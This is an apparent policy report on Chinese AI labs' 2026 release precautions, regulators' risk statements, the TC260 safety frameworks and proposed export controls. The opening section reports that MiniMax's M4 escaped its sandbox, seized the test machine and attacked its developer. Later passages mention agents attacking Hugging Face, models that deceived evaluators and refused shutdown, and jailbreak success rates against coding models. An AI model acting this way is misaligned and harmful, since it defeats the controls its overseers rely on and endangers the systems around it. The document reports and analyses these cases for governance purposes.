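MiniMax introduced M4 on 3 December, the day DeepSeek published its release policy. MiniMax described alarming behaviour during the model's development, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). M4 broke several modern encryption schemes that experts had reviewed and that had no published attacks. It also found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It combined several of these flaws to escape from its sandbox, take over the machine running the test and attack MiniMax's own systems.

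MiniMax responded with three measures:

- it reduced some of the cyber abilities of the public model;
- it will offer a separate Cyber edition only to security research institutions that meet its requirements;
- it will publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety reviews, which it hopes to finish within a few weeks.

This combines most of what the other companies had done separately and adds outside reviewers before the weights come out. The Cyber edition also addresses a weakness in Moonshot's and Tencent's approach, because defenders MiniMax approves can still get the full abilities. Anthropic distributes Mythos Preview in a similar way.

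There are also reasons to doubt MiniMax's account. Its claim that M4 broke new encryption schemes also advertises the model, and the company needed good news. 72news.ru reports that its shares had fallen by more than 90%, leaving its founder no longer a billionaire. They rose by as much as 48% the day after the launch, which Mediasat attributes to positive early reviews from testers. Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, ranked M4 only 15th of 45 models on its general index, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026). M4 could still be unusually strong at cyberattacks, since a model's abilities can be uneven, but so far the only evidence for that is MiniMax's account.

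MiniMax loses little by waiting to release M4's weights, because it already sells access to the model through its API and subscriptions. As of 4 December it had not released a downloadable version, and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reported only that the company planned one. If MiniMax names its reviewers and publishes their findings before releasing the weights, it will have done more than Z.ai did in August.

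### How far the precautions extend

The table compares the releases by practice, as of early December 2026.

| Release | Hacking ability | Safety testing | Special access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (14 August) | Raised through cyber training | Two-week review; the model card gives no results | Selected security partners before the weights | Published in August, as promised |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (24 October) | Reduced through data removal, but higher than K3's | Company's own cyber benchmark; two scores published | None reported | Promised by 4 November; probably published |
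| Hy4 (4 November) | Reduced through data removal | Internal cyber and biology tests; conclusions only | None reported | Promised, with a safety report |
| Qwen4-Max (reported in November) | Reduced | No results reported | None reported | Withheld, with no date |
| MiniMax M4 (3 December) | Partly reduced in the public version | Internal and outside reviews due before the weights | Cyber edition for approved institutions | Planned within weeks |
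| Qwen4-35B-A3B (4 December) | No reduction reported | None reported | None | Published on the day of the announcement |

Five companies took precautions in less than four months, which is too many to be an isolated gesture. The later cases also went further in some respects. Z.ai delayed a model that it had trained to hack, Moonshot and Tencent trained theirs with less hacking material, and MiniMax held back its weights pending outside review. But nearly all the effort addressed cyber risk in flagship models. Only Tencent reported a test for biological risk, and no company cited the danger that a model might resist human control as a reason for its precautions, even though MiniMax had just seen its own model escape.

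Most of the companies still intend to publish their weights. Since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, anyone has been able to download a model that scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks, and Moonshot's later filtering doesn't affect those copies. An attacker will choose the most capable model available, so precautions at several labs can't do much while one of them publishes a model that is better at hacking.

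DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which led the September count, are not among Ding and Anderson's cautious cases. DeepSeek had not closed any model under its new policy when Exame reported on it.

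## What Chinese authorities have said about AI risk

Chinese officials were warning about AI risks well before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026. During 2026 the warnings became more specific and came from more senior officials. Official policy still favoured fast adoption and open release, so a developer could have cited official statements to support either caution or speed.

### How much weight a statement carries

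The most authoritative statements come from Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven people at the top of the Communist Party. Every ministry has to respond to their priorities, but they rarely say specifically what companies must do. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns these priorities into national plans. Its Information Office publishes white papers, which largely explain Chinese policy to foreigners and are weaker evidence of what will happen to companies in China.

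Ministries and regulators can write rules, so when a senior official of the CAC, the main regulator of public AI services, describes a risk, developers have some reason to expect a rule about it. But the Foreign Ministry doesn't regulate developers, and its spokespeople mostly address other governments. Standards committees write technical guidance that regulators may later make compulsory. Think tanks and law professors can speak more freely than officials because their views don't commit anyone. Editorials in state newspapers show which arguments the authorities are willing to promote, though the English-language China Daily is written largely for foreigners.

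Official statements are also hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. An official who calls for stronger AI *anquan* may be thinking of models that escape human control, hackers, or chatbots that discuss forbidden political subjects. Control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. A general call for AI safety therefore reveals little about an official's views on frontier risks unless the official names one.

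### Warnings from the leadership

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member responsible for science and technology, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people neglect. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence without them. Concordia AI notes that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they did so in finance, government action tended to follow. But Ding was addressing a foreign audience about competition between countries, and he did not discuss what Chinese companies should release.

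In February 2025, Chinese authorities also addressed AI risk in documents for a domestic audience. At a Politburo study session that month, Xi made AI safety part of national security. The session grouped AI risks with disasters and with food and drug safety, and favoured preventing harm. A revised national emergency plan also included AI among the risks that authorities should monitor. Neither the session nor the plan brought detailed measures for frontier models.

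In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, Concordia AI reported. He told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The TC260 framework, the standards committee's guidance on AI risk, had sorted risks under similar headings since 2024, so Xi's speech apparently drew on the technical advisers' vocabulary.

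Xi also promised to help developing countries close the "intelligence gap". At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, published an eight-point action plan. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that the new organisation mainly provides access to Chinese models. If so, Xi's promise depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish weights, and a lab that withheld its best model, citing human control, would make the promise harder to keep.

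### Chemicals, biology and runaway agents

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council Information Office described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, this was apparently the first policy document in which the central government itself highlighted that combination. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. The office may have singled out chemicals to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted, rather than because it considered chemicals the greater danger.

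CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, was more explicit about priorities in a report published the same week. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over a future human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

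CAICT was more worried about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. CAICT documented these risks nine months before Z.ai's delay. Because it is close to the industry ministry, Chinese developers can't easily dismiss its findings as foreign bias.

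By May 2026, loss of control had moved from think-tank reports into government policy. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They told developers to better detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first such standard.

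On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes, evade safety limits and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done much the same to Hugging Face in July. Concordia AI reported that month that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and risks from AI in biology. These are probably the year's most relevant warnings for Chinese developers, because the CAC already decides which public AI services may launch.

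Other officials have warned about foreign models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official with that concern could reasonably want strong Chinese open models, since defenders in China can't count on access to the American ones.

### Three versions of the TC260 framework

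TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, at the start of a national cybersecurity week. For version 3.0, the committee brought together research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to version 2.0, so at least some companies knew in advance what the framework would contain.

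| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | Little discussion | Flaws spread to models built on them; criminals can train malicious versions | Stronger security management; prohibited acts for people who download and use them |
| Misuse | AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could obtain such knowledge through AI search tools | AI makes cyberattacks more automated, larger and more sophisticated |
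| Loss of control and self-improvement | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and seek power | The same could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows a tendency to improve itself |
| Requests to developers and operators | General advice | More than 30 measures, from research to everyday use | Guidance for each stage, plus a framework for managing agents |

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework mainly described risks and set out principles. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. In 2.0, TC260 told developers to make sure they can return to an earlier version of a model, and told operators to keep logs. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but none of these measures affect downloaded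 copies of a model.

In version 2.0, TC260 also advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This measure does carry over to downloaded copies of a model. About a year later, Moonshot and Tencent used the same method to exclude hacking material.

Sheehan and Singer call TC260's version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they find its only remedy, a stronger assessment of how security flaws pass from one model to the next, unsatisfying. Version 3.0 added prohibited acts for downloading and using open models, according to a state television interview relayed by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Like licence terms, these prohibitions depend on users obeying them.

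Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the three factors that determine the level: where an organisation uses the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. These factors work reasonably well for a hospital buying a diagnostic system, but they are hard to apply before an open release because the developer can't know who will use the weights, for what, or on what scale. The Shanghai framework and DeepSeek's policy are better suited to decisions about open release, since both start from what the model can do.

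The clearest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is its discussion of self-improvement. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to optimise and improve itself, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. In 2024, the committee had said that it could not rule out a future loss of control. The new framework also discusses real cases of models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*.

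Much of the new practical guidance concerns agents. Under this guidance, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky actions, and withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews likens this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. These precautions are sensible for a company that runs agents, but they don't determine whether a lab should publish a model.

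Version 3.0 of the framework also covers many risks besides extreme ones, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and supply-chain disruption from other countries' export controls. It names promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority, while also stating that development and safety are equally important. A lab that released a powerful model quickly could cite the framework in its defence.

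The framework is not legally binding, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260 also moves quickly from guidance to formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, it drafted a map of 24 current and planned standards, and ten days after version 2.0, it asked organisations to help write a standard on risk levels. Some standards from the first round, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

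The legislature has moved more slowly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for developers. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, though research is only an early step toward passing a law.

### Official support for adoption and open models

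The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI throughout the economy. That October, Sheehan and Singer judged that China was giving development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Free models make rapid adoption cheaper, though it doesn't require every model to be open.

Cheung and Wang describe several ways open weights serve the state. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the US, and outside programmers who improve a Chinese model partly make up for that shortage. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Government agencies, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University described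 open weights as infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

Gu also worried that nobody can recall weights or track where they go once they are released. Another speaker, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open models with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban the release of any weights that someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons.

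These were scholars' proposals, not policy, even though they were presented at a court's roundtable. By late July, however, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. Editors at such an account would probably not promote an idea that the leadership had rejected. The proposals also show that support for open models in China is compatible with keeping a few models closed.

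### Beijing's answer to pacing

Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September 2026. The next day the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September China Daily described Altman and Musk's support for the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". TC260 published version 3.0 the same day. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that the committee warned about recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had also given as a reason for slowing down.

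Beijing could fear losing control of AI as much as Amodei does and still reject his plan, because its terms were designed to keep China in second place. Amodei tied any slowdown to the democracies' lead over China and wanted tighter curbs on Chinese model makers. Guo's next statement, on 15 September, fits this reading. He called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and said the United Nations should lead on global governance.

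China has also shown that it will accept delay when it sets the terms, and Chinese experts can evidently imagine a pause ordered by Beijing or the UN. Companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks. A 2025 expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, recommended international emergency procedures that include halting deployment.

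Beijing's policies are harder to reconcile with the concern that AI may develop faster than people can control. Standards and emergency switches make individual systems safer but don't slow development. In their replies to Amodei, the Foreign Ministry and the state newspapers did not offer a slowdown on fairer terms, such as equal limits for both countries. UN negotiations would take years, and the AI+ plan promotes faster development. Beijing's position is consistent if the authorities regard runaway self-improvement as a distant possibility, as CAICT did in 2025, but much less so if they think it has already begun, as TC260 now writes.

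The authorities may not have settled on a view of AI safety. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Mythos, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials hadn't made up their minds about it. That would explain why one body could dismiss the alarm on the same day another repeated it.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

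The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI. Eight institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xue Lan of Tsinghua introduced it as a network that would pool China's expertise and talk to foreign safety institutes.

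CnAISDA has the expertise for serious testing, since Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both evaluate models. Its authority is much less clear. It claimed government backing at its launch, but no official had publicly endorsed it, and Concordia AI found its domestic mandate and testing capabilities uncertain. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) nevertheless describes CnAISDA's emergence as a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, though one facing substantial domestic challenges. Foreign institutes can discuss test methods with CnAISDA, but a Chinese lab has to satisfy the CAC to launch a model.

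CnAISDA may also lose its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. The organisation now has 29 founding members and Xi's personal support. But its main purpose is to share AI with developing countries, so evaluating dangerous models could easily become a secondary task.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

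The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the talks made no meaningful progress and that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Later that year, the two countries did agree that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They held no further formal talks on AI risk until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue.

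US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the China-US AI dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Bessent's aim would directly raise the issue of open-weight models, since anyone can download them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was willing to discuss incident reporting and evaluation methods, but warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. Chinese negotiators would probably resist any attempt to use the dialogue to limit Chinese releases.

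Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because those consultations also cover tariffs, either side could use AI safety as a bargaining chip. On 26 September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

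In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most promising item on the agenda for improving the conduct of Chinese labs. If officials agreed on what makes a good pre-release test, the CAC would have a model for a domestic requirement, and labs would find it harder to defend not testing.

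Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement wouldn't affect commercial releases.

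By early December the dialogue had produced an agreement to set up an incident channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI, and the American side expected exchanges on testing. Before one of the summits, McGuire had argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only pressure through export controls would change its calculations. The meagre results are compatible with his view but don't prove it, because the American side also had reservations. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and his government tightened chip restrictions on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

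## What binding rules did to releases in 2023 and 2026

Chinese regulators have twice imposed binding requirements on AI companies that had new models ready to release. In 2023 the CAC made companies wait for its approval before they opened chatbots to the public. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began registering exports of certain AI technologies and proposed to ban or license them. The CAC's rules changed launch dates. MOFCOM's proposal is much harder to tie to anything the labs did, although several of them reduced their models' hacking ability at about the same time.

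### The chatbots that waited in 2023

Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited testers on 16 March 2023. On 11 April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August and required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. Companies also had to complete a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion, which in practice meant every general chatbot.

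Companies reportedly held models back for three to six months while the CAC settled the rules and decided on the first applications. The launch dates are consistent with this. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, five and a half months after unveiling it. Alibaba took five months with its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek took four with Spark.

The approvals very probably set the launch date, because SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu. Early chatbots' embarrassing mistakes and a shortage of computing power could have caused a wait of that length, but four companies with different models and budgets would hardly have finished preparing on the same day by chance. Chinese labs were racing each other and OpenAI at the time, yet they held back working products when the authorities could block a launch and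 their domestic competitors had to wait too.

### How a service gets its filing

The procedure that came out of these rules is formally a filing, but it works like a licence:

1. The company tests its service, or hires a laboratory to do so, and writes a safety self-assessment.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office and hands over the assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, the keywords it blocks and its test questions.
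3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the model.
4. The CAC in Beijing conducts its own review and can ask for changes.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, and the company can open the service to the public.

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, set out the tests in February 2024 in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these concern "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and obscenity, and the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, the rights of other people, and accuracy. When human reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer,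 so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything political.

None of the 31 risks concerns how well a model can break into a network or help design a pathogen. A question about making a bomb might appear under terrorism, but a model could pass every test no matter how good it was at hacking. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025 and kept its emphasis on content.

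Filing soon became routine. The CAC had accepted 64 services by the end of 2023 and accepted another 238 in 2024. Companies that build an app on another company's filed model need only a simpler registration with the local office. Developers learned what the reviewers wanted and could prepare the keyword lists and question banks while a model was still in training. By 2026 Chinese companies were releasing more than a dozen models in some months, so filing was evidently no longer delaying them as it had in 2023.

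### Why downloads mostly fall outside it

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there, and they contain no separate procedure for publishing weights. If a developer posts a model for download and another company runs it as a public chatbot, the company running the chatbot has to file.

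Alibaba released its model weights and its chatbot on different schedules in 2023. It published the weights of Qwen-7B, a small model, on 3 August, before the measures took effect, but held back Tongyi Qianwen for approval and opened it to the public nearly six weeks later. In the meantime, anyone abroad could run a Qwen model while ordinary users in China waited for the chatbot. The comparison isn't perfect, because Qwen-7B was less capable than the hosted model.

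Most large developers also run a hosted service in China, which they must file with the CAC, and some of the work they do for that filing, such as cleaning the training data, also affects the weights. But a company can reach a 95% refusal rate by relying heavily on keyword filters, which aren't part of the weights. The filing therefore gives a foreign user of the weights little assurance about content and almost none about dangerous capabilities.

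### CAICT's assessments

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs its own safety assessments. In 2024 it began publishing results from an AI safety benchmark through the AI Industry Alliance. Companies can also submit products to CAICT's "Trusted AI" evaluations and advertise a good result. These assessments have sometimes come closer to testing for frontier risks than the CAC's tests do. CAICT's 2025 test of coding models, for example, directly covered hacking.

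But the assessments are voluntary and have no legal force, so a result can neither block a filing nor replace one. CAICT tested the coding models after their weights were public, so its ratings could warn users and embarrass developers but could not delay their release. Tests like these could still become compulsory, as some of the alliance's earlier recommendations did. Until then, a developer can ignore CAICT with some damage to its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

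### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require licences for 26. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI additions.

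Two of the AI items deal with hacking, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, adapt it and hide it from detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

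It is unclear whether a general-purpose language model could fall under the ban. Writing attack code is one of thousands of things such a model can do, and its developer may never have intended it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a product's technical performance, actual functions and intended use rather than rely on its name or category. A company that wanted to be sure of avoiding the ban would have a reason to make its model worse at attacks, so the draft could encourage reductions like those Moonshot and Tencent made.

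The ministries would also require a licence to export the core technology of leading language models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that measure computing effort;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is at a "globally leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

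ChinaTalk (2026) compared existing models with these conditions. According to estimates, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than two trillion parameters. MiniMax M4, with 2.74 trillion, has since passed that mark too.

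The top-ten condition could cover far more models. It doesn't specify a ranking, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, training efficiency, safety performance or even the number of requests it handles worldwide. A lab that made its model one of the ten safest in the world could therefore bring it under export control, even though the rule is meant to encourage safer releases.

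Other AI items would restrict models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, and ban the export of models trained on the more sensitive "core data". Hacking is a small part of the list, which also covers chip design, large computing clusters, voiceprint recognition and the translation of ethnic minority languages.

The ministries had not finalised the list by early December. Public comments were due by 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. MOFCOM took more than six months to finalise its previous additions, on battery technology, in 2025, so the wait isn't a sign that the proposal has stalled.

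### What counts as exporting a model

A developer can give foreigners access to a model in several ways, while a physical good such as gallium has to cross a border. In a statement that IT之家 reproduced on the day of the announcement, MOFCOM said the test was whether restricted technology moved from inside China to outside it. The table shows how the ministry would treat models in the licensed category.

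| How people abroad get the model | Under the controls? | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, app, website or other hosted service | No | No licence |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No | No licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licence possible |
| Another company's servers abroad | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| New open-weight release | Yes | Automatic licence possible |
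| Technology already published openly | No | No licence |

MOFCOM describes the automatic licence as close to approval on filing. A lab that wanted to publish a three-trillion-parameter model would have to declare it, but the ministry promises not to make the lab wait. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer apply to them.

These concessions for open release cover only the licensed category. If officials decided that a model's weights contained the banned malicious-code technology, the developer could not use the automatic licence. MOFCOM's exclusion for hosted services likewise refers to restricted models, so it is unclear how the rules would treat an API that gave foreigners access to a banned capability. The malicious-code item is therefore the only part of the draft that might stop an open release because the model is dangerous, and it is one of the hardest parts to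 interpret.

Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register before transferring its ownership abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. They must also register exports they had begun but not completed. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is gathering data to decide what it will eventually license.

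Publishing weights arguably counts as licensing technology for use abroad, since a permissive licence gives everyone the right to use them. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. At least two companies seem to have read the rules this way. On 22 October a commentary account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process took six days at most, so the new rule hardly delayed these two companies. The broadcaster had an interest in making the system look easy, but such a short process left little time for a serious safety review.

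The draft could even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public stays outside the controls. A lab that rushed to do so would have less time for testing.

### Keeping technology in China and making releases safer

MOFCOM gives both safety and openness as aims. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure and government systems. A later commentary, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, cited the same technology to argue that uncontrolled proliferation is itself a danger.

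A government could write much the same list to keep valuable technology away from rivals. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber items as mainly protecting the state. Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls. In 2020 MOFCOM added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. ChinaTalk also links the new registration rule on changes of ownership to Manus, an agent start-up founded in China. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

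The two aims can lead to the same restriction. Suppose a lab has an open-weight model that is very good at attacking power grids. An official worried about criminals and an official worried about the US armed forces would both want to keep the weights in China. But the first would also want the lab to test the model, fix its weaknesses and limit who could use it at home, while the second might let Chinese security agencies and companies use it at full strength. Export controls restrict only foreign access. They don't require a dangerous-capability test or stop a criminal inside China from using the model.

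The leniency towards hosted services fits either aim, since the developer keeps the weights and controls who uses them. The treatment of solar technology suggests that the strictness of the rules doesn't depend on the dangers of frontier AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the solar restrictions the toughest of the three sectors, because they could cover equipment as well as know-how and offer none of the concessions available to AI. Solar panels raise no fears about losing human control, but China leads the world in making them.

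### Did the draft make labs cut hacking ability?

Ding and Anderson report that the cuts at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot followed the proposed ban. The public announcements did come in that order, but this is weak evidence of when the companies decided.

The published draft almost certainly didn't cause the changes in Moonshot's or Tencent's training data. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared, and by then it had filtered the training material, trained the model and compared it with an unrestricted version. Eight days is too short for all of that on a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, even if Moonshot applied the filter only late in training. Tencent had 19 days before it released Hy4, which is also very little time to sort defensive from offensive material and train on the result.

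Z.ai acted earlier still. It announced its two-week delay for GLM-5.3 nine weeks before the draft.

However, companies may have known what was coming. MOFCOM said it had consulted research institutes, industry groups and major companies before publishing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports closed-door talks since June, led by MOFCOM, about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The state planning agency took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models in China.

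Z.ai, the first lab to delay a flagship for safety reasons, took part in the reported talks, and so did Alibaba. That supports the idea that the labs were responding to rules they expected. But the talks concerned foreign access, not hacking in particular. Z.ai also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and advertised its scores, which would have been a poor way to prepare for a ban on exporting that ability. Gradient Flow doesn't name Moonshot or Tencent among the participants, although Moonshot could easily have heard about the talks from Alibaba, one of its lead investors.

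The labs mostly didn't react to other parts of the draft, as they should have if the expected rules were the main cause. Moonshot and MiniMax went well over the two-trillion-parameter threshold. Tencent tested whether Hy4 could help with biological experiments, though the draft has no item on AI-assisted biology. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler reason at an event in November. He said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

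Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights is the most likely effect of the draft itself. A company can make that decision quickly, and Akin found as late as 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled, so a cautious legal department might well have advised waiting. But MOFCOM had promised automatic licences for open releases, and Alibaba had kept large models closed before. Legal uncertainty probably made it easier for Alibaba to act on a commercial preference it already had.

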